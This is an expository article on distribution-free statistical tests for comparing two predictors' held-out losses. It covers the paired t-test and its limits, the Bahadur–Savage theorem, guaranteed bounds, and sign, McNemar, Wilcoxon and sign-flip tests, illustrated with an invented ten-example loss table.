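# Distribution-free tests for comparing the held-out losses of trained predictors

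## Held-out losses and four meanings of "equally good"

A predictor is a trained model with fixed parameters, such as a spam filter or a weather model. To compare two predictors, people usually run both on held-out examples, which neither was trained on, and score each answer with a loss, a number that is higher for worse answers. The two average losses are almost never exactly equal. A statistical test is a rule for deciding whether the gap is more than chance variation from which examples were in the test set. Distribution-free tests do this without assuming that the losses follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. This is useful because many losses take only the values zero and one, and others are mostly tiny with a few huge values.

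Tests that compare held-out losses can inform important decisions. Krueger, Panknin and Braun (2012), in *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing*, use such tests to choose among candidates, and one of their runs starts with roughly 600 configurations and discards those that do clearly worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines two language models competing for deployment, one of them 2.5 points ahead on a mathematics test and about three points behind on two others. Someone who wants to replace a model with a cheaper one hopes instead to find no important difference. A reader of a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by average score, has to decide whether the fourth-place model is really worse than the third. In the last two cases, one might conclude that the models are "equally good", but that phrase has at least four meanings, and evidence for one can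 be useless for another.

### The table of losses

Every comparison starts from a table of each predictor's pointwise loss on each held-out example. The invented table below has ten examples, with losses between 0 and 1.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
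| Loss of B | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| D | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.40 | +0.50 |

The bottom row is the loss difference D, A's loss minus B's loss on the same example. Positive values favour B.

A has a lower loss than B on eight of the ten examples, though never by more than 0.08, and a much higher loss on the other two, examples 9 and 10. A's average loss is 0.271 and B's is 0.217, a difference of 0.054 in B's favor. Without examples 9 and 10, A's average would be lower than B's by 0.045. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, from a few large reversals, or from two systems that solve different subsets.

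Finding which predictor did better on these ten examples takes only arithmetic, not a statistical test. Occasionally that is all we want to know. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving-theory exam whose questions are public. Usually, though, we care about examples that nobody has collected yet. Miller therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and asks about the average over that population. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, allow for both targets, the average over one fixed benchmark and the expected score on items from a population.

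A predictor's risk is its expected loss on a new example from the population that the test examples represent. The difference between A's risk and B's risk is E[D], the expected value of D, and the 0.054 in the table is an estimate of it. Risk describes one particular trained model, not how well the same training method would do on fresh training data. A language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so its risk averages over that randomness as well as over the questions.

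### Why both predictors need the same examples

Wang observes that a ten-point gap between two students' exam scores is stronger evidence that the higher scorer is the better student if both took the same exam. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier.

The gain shows up in the variance of the average difference over n examples:

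Var(mean of D) = [Var(loss of A) + Var(loss of B) − 2 Cov(loss of A, loss of B)] / n

With separate test sets the covariance term is zero. With a shared test set it is usually positive, since models tend to find the same questions hard, and so the variance falls. Miller calls this a "free" reduction. If the two losses have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance drops by half. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

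Wang calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, the gap between them must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual level in an unpaired analysis, but only about 8 in a paired one. If each model also answers every problem many times and the analyst averages the results, 2 to 4 points are enough. An analyst who kept only the two models' average losses can't get these improvements, because calculating the covariance requires knowing which losses belong to the same example.

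### The vocabulary of testing

A test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement about the population that the analyst tries to reject, such as "A and B have the same risk." The analyst then uses the observed values of D to compute a test statistic, a single number chosen so that it tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false.

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation also supposes that every other assumption behind the test is true, which textbooks often leave out. A small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that another assumption failed, for instance because somebody ran several analyses and reported the most striking one. The p-value is never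 the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people persist in reading it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods.

The analyst fixes a threshold before seeing the data, most often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. If the test is valid, this threshold is its level, the highest probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Power is the probability of rejecting a false one. It depends on how far the hypothesis is from the truth and on the number of examples, and it can be low even when the test is valid.

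Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether leaderboard comparisons had enough questions to reach the conventional power of 0.8 at a level of 0.05. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs did not. Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 4 of the 9 pairs of models ranked next to each other did not. For such pairs, a failure to reject is unsurprising whether or not the models differ, so it cannot establish that they are equal. Papers often describe non-significant results as equality anyway. Krueger and colleagues, for example, describe configurations as having "performed equally well" when a test finds no significant effect among them.

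Most of the tests also assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same population. Ten questions about a single reading passage would not be independent, since a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong.

A test is distribution-free if its probability of a false rejection stays below the chosen level for every loss distribution that the null hypothesis allows. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) includes the same requirement in its definition of a valid test. Distribution-free tests still make assumptions. Greenland and colleagues note that even "non-parametric" methods, the wider family to which these tests belong, depend on random sampling or randomization. The guarantee also covers only the distributions that the null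 hypothesis allows, so a test can be distribution-free for one null hypothesis and badly unreliable for another that sounds much like it. This is why it matters what "equally good" means.

### Equal risk, balanced signs, symmetry and a margin

The most common meaning is equal risk, E[D] = 0. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, define equal accuracy this way for economists who compare forecasts. This meaning is natural when losses add up. For example, if the loss is money, a firm that uses a predictor ten thousand times loses roughly ten thousand times the risk, and two rare, large losses can outweigh eight small savings.

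We can also call A and B equally good if D is as likely to be positive as negative, so that each has the same chance of having the lower loss on a new example. Under this definition, which we call balanced signs, the size of the difference in losses does not matter. Luo and Barber's framework can compare predictors either by the difference in their losses or by how often each has the smaller loss.

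Diebold and Lopez describe balanced signs as a zero median for D, but when ties are common, D can have a zero median without balanced signs. Suppose the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and both models are right on the same 70% of questions. Then D is zero on at least 70% of questions and its median is zero, even if B is right on all the rest and A on none. Diebold and Lopez also write that the zero-median null hypothesis "differs slightly in spirit" from equal risk. The difference is more than slight with data like the ten examples above, where the signs favour A and the mean favours B.

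A stricter meaning is that the loss difference D is symmetric about zero, so a gap of any given size is equally likely to favour A or B. This holds if the two losses on each example can be swapped without changing any probabilities. Two separate runs of the same language model meet this condition, because it makes no difference which run is labelled A. D can also be symmetric when the losses can't be swapped. For example, if A's loss is always 0.5 and B's is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, D is symmetric even though only B's loss varies.

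The remaining meaning is approximate equality. Two different models rarely have exactly the same risk, and with enough examples a test will detect a difference too small to matter. The analyst therefore chooses an equivalence margin, the largest risk difference to treat as negligible, normally before seeing the data, and calls the predictors equally good if E[D] is within this margin of zero. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which compares pairs of models drawn from a top 50, uses a margin of 2 points. The right margin depends on how much a difference in loss matters to the person choosing between the predictors, so no formula supplies it.

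Four small populations show how these meanings relate. The values in each row are equally likely, and the last column uses a margin of 0.02.

| Possible values of D | E[D] | Chance that A wins / B wins | Symmetric? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.1, +0.2 | 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | no | yes |
| −0.1, +0.3 | +0.1 | 1/2, 1/2 | no | no |
| −0.2, −0.2, +0.1, +0.3 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | no | yes |
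| −0.01 only | −0.01 | 1, 0 | no | yes |

Equal risk and an even split of wins do not imply each other. In the row with −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2, the risks are equal but A wins twice as often as B. With −0.1 and +0.3, the wins are even but B has the lower risk. Symmetry implies both properties when losses are bounded, but the row with four values has both without being symmetric. When D is always −0.01, A wins every time and the predictors still count as equivalent.

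Whether D is symmetric depends on how the two predictors' losses pair up on each example, so D can be lopsided even when the two loss distributions are identical. Suppose A's losses on three equally common kinds of example are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and B's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss distributions are the same, but D takes the values −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2. This is a counterexample, with a shift of zero, to Diebold and Lopez's suggestion that D will be symmetric if the two loss distributions are the same up to a shift.

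When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, D can only be −1, 0 or +1, and E[D] is the chance that B alone is right minus the chance that A alone is right. Equal risk, balanced signs and symmetry are then the same condition. They can differ only when losses take more than two values, as with squared error or partial credit.

The ten differences in the invented table are a sample, so they cannot by themselves establish what is true of the population. B's advantage rests entirely on two examples, and another ten draws might contain none like them, or four. A larger version of the data has 100 separately drawn examples that happen to repeat the same pattern ten times. Copying the original ten results ten times over would add no information and would break the i.i.d. assumption. The larger version provides more evidence but keeps the same proportions, with A winning 80 examples and B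 winning 20, and the mean of D is still 0.054.

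## Testing the mean difference in loss: the paired t-test and its limits

In the larger version of the invented data, B's average loss over 100 examples is 0.054 lower than A's. This difference is evidence that B has the lower risk only if it is large compared with how much it would vary between samples of 100 examples. The paired t-test estimates that variation from the spread of the loss differences. Its null hypothesis is equal risk, E[D] = 0.

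### The t statistic

Write D̄ for the average of the n differences. Their sample variance is

s² = [(D₁ − D̄)² + … + (Dₙ − D̄)²] / (n − 1)

If the examples are independent, the variance of the average is Var(D)/n. Its estimated standard deviation, the standard error, is therefore s/√n. The test statistic is the number of standard errors between the average and zero:

t = D̄ / (s/√n)

If D is normally distributed with mean zero, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This bell-shaped curve has heavier tails than the normal because s is only an estimate. The two-sided p-value is the area under the curve, on both sides, at least as far from zero as the observed t. At a level of 0.05, the test rejects when t is beyond ±2.26 with 10 examples and beyond ±1.98 with 100. For very large n, the threshold approaches ±1.96, as for a normal distribution.

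| | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of D | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| s | 0.211 | 0.201 |
| Standard error | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| t | 0.81 | 2.68 |
| p | 0.44 | 0.009 |
| 95% interval for E[D] | −0.097 to 0.205 | 0.014 to 0.094 |

The 95% interval in the last row contains every value of E[D] that the same test would not reject at 0.05. With 10 examples, it runs from a sizeable advantage for A to a larger one for B, so p = 0.44 is not evidence that the predictors are equally good. With 100 examples, the test rejects equal risk in favour of B, even though A has the lower loss on 80 of them. This can happen because the t-test compares the predictors' risks, not how often each has the lower loss.

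A larger difference can be less significant if it comes from a smaller test. In Miller's hypothetical comparison of two models, one leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, and the paired confidence interval for that lead is 1.2 to 3.8 points. The other leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which is much smaller, but the interval is −1.0 to 7.2 points, which includes zero.

### How pairing shrinks the standard error

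The variance of D is the sum of the two losses' variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing helps most when the losses rise and fall together. Yeh (2000) points out in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* that in the extreme case, where A is worse than B by the same amount on every example, s is zero however much the losses vary.

In the ten-example table, A's losses have variance 0.0487, B's have variance 0.0022, and the covariance is 0.0031. The variance of D is therefore 0.0446, compared with 0.0509 if the losses had been uncorrelated. Pairing reduces the variance by only 12% because most of the variance comes from the two examples where A fails and B does not. On the other eight, both predictors tend to have higher losses on the same examples. The correlation there is 0.89, and pairing removes 89% of the variance.

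Yeh measured such correlations for two programs that look for grammatical relations, such as subjects and objects, in text. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.53 on nine of ten subsets of the test data and near zero on the tenth. Among 40 comparisons between variants of one program, every correlation was positive and 37 were at least 0.5. If the two losses are equally variable, an analyst who ignores a correlation of 0.5 gets a standard error 1.41 times too large, and at 0.8 it is 2.24 times too large, so real differences can go undetected. Wang more recently measured language models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score on many evaluations. For two models of similar accuracy, this means a correlation of about 0.5.

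Averaging repeated answers reduces the standard error further, as it did on HumanEval. Wang also compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), so the second figure compares two groups of five predictors. After averaging, n is still 500, because five answers to one question are not independent examples, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were. Questions that come in related groups need a different standard error, which a later section covers.

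### What the central limit theorem supplies

Loss differences are rarely normal. In the invented data they form two clumps, one just below zero and one around 0.45. The usual justification for the t-test is therefore the central limit theorem. If the examples are i.i.d. and D has finite variance, the distribution of √n(D̄ − E[D]) approaches a normal distribution as n grows, whatever the shape of D's distribution. Since s also approaches the true standard deviation, t is approximately standard normal when n is large and the risks are equal. How large n must be depends on the distribution of D, which the analyst doesn't know.

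Rare large losses can make the approximation fail. Suppose D takes the eight small negative values from the table, equally often, with total probability 10/11, and +0.45 with probability 1/11, so that E[D] is exactly zero. In 39% of samples of ten, +0.45 does not appear. All ten differences are then negative and close together, and t is below −2.26 in every such sample. At a nominal level of 0.05, we would therefore reject a true null hypothesis at least 39% of the time and conclude that A is the better predictor. With 100 examples, the chance of missing every large loss falls below 1 in 10,000, but a rarer and larger loss would cause the same problem.

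With right-or-wrong scoring, the paired t-test can be unreliable when the two predictors seldom disagree, as when both are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Suppose that on 20 questions B alone is right on four and A alone on none. The t-test gives t = 2.18 and p = 0.042. But if the risks are equal, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, and four disagreements all fall on one side with probability 1/8. The number of disagreements is a better guide to the test's reliability than the number of questions, since adding questions does not help if it adds no disagreements. With the same four disagreements among 1,000 questions, the t-test still gives p = 0.045.

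Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for any evaluation with many questions and finite variance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this for benchmarks with thousands of examples but object to it below a few hundred. Many benchmarks are that small; their examples include a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine-learning contests.

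To measure the error, they simulated evaluations with known accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, or 80,000 datasets in all. They then counted how often an interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The error was larger for smaller datasets.

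That average combines accuracies in the middle of the range, where the interval does fairly well, with extreme ones, where it does badly. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 13% chance of answering all the questions on a 100-question test correctly. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval contains only 100%, so it misses the true accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width intervals in real results, on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. For a single accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval, which does not shrink to a point, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior distribution over possible accuracies.

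They also simulated two models answering the same questions, with correlated results. On small datasets the paired normal interval again fell well short of its stated coverage, while a Bayesian interval did much better. The Bayesian interval did better partly because the main simulation drew the accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they fixed the two accuracies to be equal, the two kinds of interval had very similar coverage, and the Bayesian one did better only as the difference in accuracy grew. A test's false rejection rate depends only on how it behaves when the risks are equal, so these results are stronger evidence against normal error bars on small benchmarks than against the paired test of equal risk.

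Simulations cover only the distributions chosen for them. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, consider the worst case among all distributions between 0 and 1. One such distribution is a loss that equals 1 with a tiny probability p and 0 otherwise. For any sample size, p can be so small that the sample almost certainly contains only zeros. The normal interval is then the single point 0 and misses the true mean, p. The bootstrap, which recomputes the average on many datasets resampled from the observed one, fails in the same way because resampling zeros produces only zeros. The guaranteed coverage of both intervals over all distributions between 0 and 1 is therefore zero at every sample size.

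This is compatible with the central limit theorem, which holds one distribution fixed while n grows, because the bad distribution here changes with n. Novak (2020), in *On the T-test*, shows that the problem persists among bounded distributions with mean zero and variance one. For any threshold and sample size, some distribution in this class makes the true probability of exceeding the threshold differ from Student's figure by roughly a quarter or more. Novak concludes that the t-test "should not be recommended in its present form". That seems too harsh for an analyst with hundreds of examples and no sign of rare large losses, but the result does mean that the t-test is not distribution-free for the hypothesis of equal risk.

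### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

A cleverer test of the mean might seem to be the answer. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that there isn't one unless the analyst can rule some distributions out. Their theorem applies to i.i.d. data from any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
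- Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
- Mixing two distributions in the class, in any proportions, gives another distribution in the class.

Over such a class, a level-α test of E[D] = 0 has power at most α against every alternative. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. Collecting data in stages does not help either. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the original theorem also covers plans in which the analyst looks at each result before deciding whether to draw another, provided that sampling is certain to stop eventually.

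The proof mixes in a loss so rare that the sample almost surely misses it, and so large that it changes the mean anyway. Let P be a distribution of D under which B is better, with mean μ > 0. Build a new distribution Q that behaves like P with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε gives the single value

z = −(1 − ε)μ / ε

The mean of Q is (1 − ε)μ + εz = 0, so under Q the predictors have equal risk. A sample of n examples from Q contains no z with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and it is then just a sample from P. A test of level α must therefore satisfy

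α ≥ (probability of rejecting under Q) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ × (probability of rejecting under P)

As ε shrinks towards zero with n fixed, (1 − ε)ⁿ approaches one, so the power, which is the probability of rejecting under P, is at most α. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) uses the same mixture to prove a matching result for e-values, a measure of evidence explained in the section on testing after every example.

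In the invented data, μ is about 0.054. Let ε be 1 in 100,000, so that z is about −5,400. If B's loss exceeds A's by 5,400 on one example in 100,000, the two risks are equal, but a sample of 100 examples has a 99.9% probability of containing no such example. The t-test would still give p = 0.009 for the same hundred rows. Whether a loss can be this large depends on how it is defined. Logarithmic loss, for instance, is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct answer, and has no upper limit.

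Assuming a finite variance does not help, because Q has a finite variance whenever P does. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) gives an example of two distributions with finite variance that both produce −A on all but a tiny fraction of draws. One has a mean of −A, and the other has a mean of 0 because of a rare, large positive value. A sample that consists entirely of −A could have come from either. Romano and Wolf note that the theorem holds even if all moments (the expected values of D, D², D³ and so on) are finite. They also state that, as a consequence, any method that is certain to give a finite interval under even one distribution in the class has a guaranteed coverage of zero over the class.

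The theorem also applies to tests of equivalence, which are meant to show that E[D] is within a given margin of zero. If such a test has level α for every distribution outside the margin, its power is at most α even when the risks are identical. The argument is the same: a rare loss can move E[D] outside the margin without visibly changing the sample. Without some restriction on the losses, held-out data cannot be used to establish either that two risks differ or that they are nearly the same.

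### What a known bound buys, and what it costs

If every loss lies between 0 and 1, D lies between −1 and 1, so the second condition of the theorem fails. The proof then fails too, because z cannot be lower than −1. A value of −1 would have to occur on about 5% of examples to cancel a mean of 0.054, and a sample of 100 would miss it with probability of only about 0.5%. The bound has to come from the definition of the loss rather than the largest loss in the sample, because the sample may have missed larger losses.

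A bound does not repair the t-test, as Romano and Wolf's rare loss between 0 and 1 shows, but it makes other methods possible. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives for variables with any known ranges. For n independent differences between −1 and 1, it becomes

P(|D̄ − E[D]| ≥ h) ≤ 2 exp(−nh²/2)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives h = √(2 ln 40 / n), or about 0.27 for n = 100. The interval D̄ ± 0.27 contains E[D] with probability at least 95% for every distribution on that range. In the example it runs from −0.22 to 0.33, so B's advantage is no longer significant. The t interval, by comparison, has a half-width of 0.04. If the average stayed at 0.054, it would take about 2,500 examples for Hoeffding's interval to exclude zero, but fewer than 60 for the t interval.

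Hoeffding's interval is so wide because it allows for the largest variance that the range permits. That is 1, for a D that is always −1 or +1, while the variance in the example is about 0.04. Variance-adaptive bounds use the sample variance and still guarantee their coverage. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derived a well-known one. In the form that Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, give, rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, its 95% half-width is

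s √(2 ln 80 / n) + 14 ln 80 / (3(n − 1))

The first term shrinks when the differences vary little. The second allows for the chance that the sample variance is misleadingly small, and it is the larger of the two until n is large. The table gives the half-widths for the invented data if the same proportions continued as n grew.

| Examples | t interval (approximate) | Hoeffding (guaranteed) | Maurer and Pontil (guaranteed) |
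|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.008 |

Adapting to the variance barely narrows the interval at 100 examples, but at 1,000 it more than halves the width, and B's advantage of 0.054 becomes significant with a guarantee. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that betting methods, which the section on testing after every example explains, give narrower intervals than Maurer and Pontil's in large samples. Romano and Wolf constructed a guaranteed interval for bounded data whose width approaches that of the normal interval as n grows, so the extra width eventually becomes negligible, though it is still considerable with a few hundred examples. An analyst with the hundred invented rows could reasonably prefer the t interval, since large losses turned up 20 times and are hardly a rare event that the sample might have missed. The case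 for a guaranteed interval is stronger when only a few rows, or none, contain the failures that matter.

A guaranteed test can show that B is better even if D has only a known lower bound. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) develops such tests, which in its experiments have substantially more power than earlier guaranteed methods, including betting. D has a lower bound whenever B's loss has an upper bound and A's loss cannot be negative. For example, B's design might limit its worst error, while A's errors can be arbitrarily large. The same data could not support a guaranteed claim that A is better, or that the two risks are within a margin of each other, because an unseen large loss for A could make either claim false.

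If neither loss has an upper limit, the analyst can impose one by choosing a cap and counting every loss above it as equal to the cap. The guarantee then applies to the difference in capped risk, and a predictor whose rare losses far exceed the cap will look better than it is.

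## Sign, signed-rank and permutation tests for two predictors

A rare large loss can distort the result of a t-test because the test uses the sizes of the loss differences. The sign test is the simplest remedy. It ignores the sizes and counts how often each predictor has the lower loss. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the ranks of the sizes, and the sign-flip permutation test uses the sizes themselves. All three tests assume independent examples.

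### The sign test

Set aside any examples where D is zero, and call the number left m. The test statistic is the number of these on which D is positive, meaning that B had the lower loss. If A and B are equally likely to win, each sign is like the toss of a fair coin, and B's number of wins follows a binomial distribution:

P(B wins k times) = C(m, k) / 2ᵐ

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of m examples. In the ten-example table, B wins twice. The probability of two or fewer wins is (1 + 10 + 45)/1024. Doubling it to include equally lopsided results in B's favour gives a two-sided p-value of 0.11.

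The sign test's null hypothesis is that the loss difference D satisfies P(D > 0) = P(D < 0). The test keeps its level at every sample size, for every distribution of D that satisfies this condition. The Bahadur–Savage construction does not undermine the test, because a loss that occurs once in 100,000 examples, however large, hardly changes the probability that one predictor has a lower loss than the other.

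Dropping ties is valid because, under the null hypothesis, a nonzero difference is still equally likely to have either sign. Because the test uses only counts, few p-values are possible. With ten examples, it rejects at 0.05 only if one predictor wins at least nine, which happens 2.1% of the time under the null hypothesis. With five examples, it can never reject at that level, since even five wins out of five give p = 2/32 = 0.0625.

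### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores

When each answer is either right or wrong, D is non-zero only where exactly one predictor is right. The exact version of McNemar's test is the sign test on these cases. For example, *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare how well two language models find the dictionary forms of Yiddish words.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example with 20 problems. Two methods are both right on 7 and both wrong on 4. Only the new method is right on 8, and only the old one is right on 1. Under the null hypothesis, the number of these nine problems that the new method gets right has the same distribution as the number of heads in nine fair coin tosses, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × (9 + 1)/512 = 0.039.

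With many disagreements, analysts often replace the binomial calculation with an approximation. If b and c are the numbers of examples that only B and only A get right, the statistic that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The analyst compares the statistic with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. When the disagreements split 8 to 1, the statistic equals 4 and p = 0.046. The software library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* switches to this approximation at 25 disagreements, though a computer can do the exact calculation for far more.

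Examples on which two predictors agree don't help show which is better, but they do affect the size of the difference. The statement in the Ukrainian study that such examples "carry no information about a difference between them" is therefore right only about the difference's direction. If one predictor alone is correct on 8 problems and the other alone on 1, p is 0.039 whether there are 20 problems or 2,000, but the gap in accuracy is 35 percentage points with 20 problems and 0.35 points with 2,000. Showing that two predictors are nearly equal therefore requires the examples on which they agree.

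For such scores, the signs are balanced exactly when the risks are equal, so the exact McNemar test also tests equal risk, without relying on a central limit theorem. When there are four disagreements and all favor the same predictor, its p-value is 1/8, as calculated in the previous section.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by absolute value, with rank 1 for the smallest. Its statistic, W⁺, is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences. In the ten-example table, the two positive differences have ranks 9 and 10, so W⁺ = 19, and the ranks of the negative ones add up to 36.

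The null hypothesis is that D is symmetric about zero. Each rank is then equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference, independently of the other signs, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns are equally probable. W⁺ is 19 or less in 221 of them. Doubling this count for a two-sided test gives p = 442/1024 ≈ 0.43. For large n, W⁺ is approximately normal with mean n(n + 1)/4 and, without ties, variance n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24.

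Differences with the same absolute value share the average of their ranks. As Urbano (2026) recounts in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Wilcoxon dropped zero differences, and most software still does. Pratt's alternative ranks the zeros but leaves their ranks out of the sum. Either way, shared ranks change the null distribution, so the standard tables are no longer exact, but listing all the sign patterns for the observed ranks still gives an exact p-value.

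W⁺ is easier to interpret as a count of pairs than as a sum of ranks. It equals the number of pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself, whose two values of D add up to more than zero. The ten examples form 55 pairs, and the sum is positive in the 19 that include example 9 or 10, so W⁺ is 19. Roughly speaking, the Wilcoxon test therefore compares the predictors' total losses on two examples at a time.

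### Flipping the signs of the differences

The sign-flip test uses the ordinary sum of the differences. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, traces it to Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants. Fifteen pairs allow 32,768 patterns of signs, a great deal of work without a computer. The steps are:

1. Add up the observed differences.
2. Give the same absolute values every possible pattern of plus and minus signs, and add up each version.
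3. The two-sided p-value is the fraction of these sums, including the observed one, that are at least as far from zero as the observed sum.

In the ten-example table, the differences sum to 0.54. If 0.40 and 0.50 have the same sign, they add up to 0.90 in absolute value, and the eight small differences can reduce this by at most 0.36, so the absolute sum is at least 0.54. If they have opposite signs, the absolute sum is at most 0.46. Exactly half of the sign patterns therefore give an absolute sum of at least 0.54, so p = 0.5.

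The test is exact if D is symmetric about zero, which is the Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis. Given the absolute values of the differences, every pattern of signs is then equally likely, so the observed pattern falls among the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time. Hemerik proves this for any statistic. Replacing the differences with their signed ranks gives the Wilcoxon test, and replacing them with +1 and −1 gives the sign test. For right-or-wrong scores, every non-zero difference has the same size, so all three tests give the same p-value if calculated exactly.

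Ties need no special treatment because a zero difference adds nothing to any of the sums. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) leaves them out, which does not change the result.

With 100 examples there are too many sign patterns to list, so the analyst draws B at random and uses p = (1 + number at least as extreme) / (B + 1). *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) notes that the test keeps its level for any fixed B. A small B only makes the p-value coarse. Chandrahas's library lists all the patterns for up to 12 examples. Yeh listed them all for up to 20 and drew 1,048,576 random patterns for larger sets.

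Yeh also used the idea for scores that are not averages over examples, such as precision, the fraction of a program's responses that are correct. Yeh took the responses that only one of two programs had given, randomly reassigned them between the two programs instead of flipping differences, and recalculated both precisions each time. In one comparison the programs had precisions of 49% and 64%. A chi-square test that treated their results as independent gave a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, and the reassignment test gave one below 0.04.

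### When the tests favour different predictors

The larger version of the invented data, with 100 examples in the same proportions, gives significant results in both directions.

| Test | p, 10 examples | p, 100 examples | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.11 | 0.000000001 | A |
| Wilcoxon | 0.43 | 0.014 | A |
| Sign-flip of the mean | 0.50 | 0.008 | B |
| Paired t | 0.44 | 0.009 | B |

In the sign test, A's 80 wins to B's 20 are six standard deviations from an even split. In the Wilcoxon test, W⁺ is 1,810 and its expected value under symmetry is 2,525, so z = −2.46. The sign-flip test gives nearly the same result as the t-test.

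These results are all correct, because which predictor is better depends here on how many losses we intend to add up. Suppose that the population has the same proportions as the sample. Then A has the lower loss on one new example with probability 0.8, which the sign test detects. A has the lower total loss on two new examples only if neither brings one of its large losses. This has probability 0.64, which the Wilcoxon test detects. On ten new examples, the probability that A has the lower total falls to about 0.18, and on a thousand, B is practically certain to have the lower total. The t-test and the sign-flip test of the mean address this long run.

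### Why skewed differences mislead the Wilcoxon test

Many people replace the t-test with the Wilcoxon test when losses are not normal. This works if D is symmetric, because its mean and median are then both at the centre of symmetry. If D is not symmetric, the test can reject a true hypothesis of equal risk, and does so more often as the sample grows.

In the population from the first section, D is −0.1 with probability 2/3 and +0.2 with probability 1/3. The risks are equal, but the sum of two independent draws is positive with probability 5/9, so W⁺ tends to exceed its null mean. The excess grows like n², while the standard deviation of W⁺ grows only like n^1.5. A sample with exactly the population's proportions gives z of about 1 with 99 examples and about 10 with 9,900. The Wilcoxon test therefore favours B in this population, whereas the sign test would favour A.

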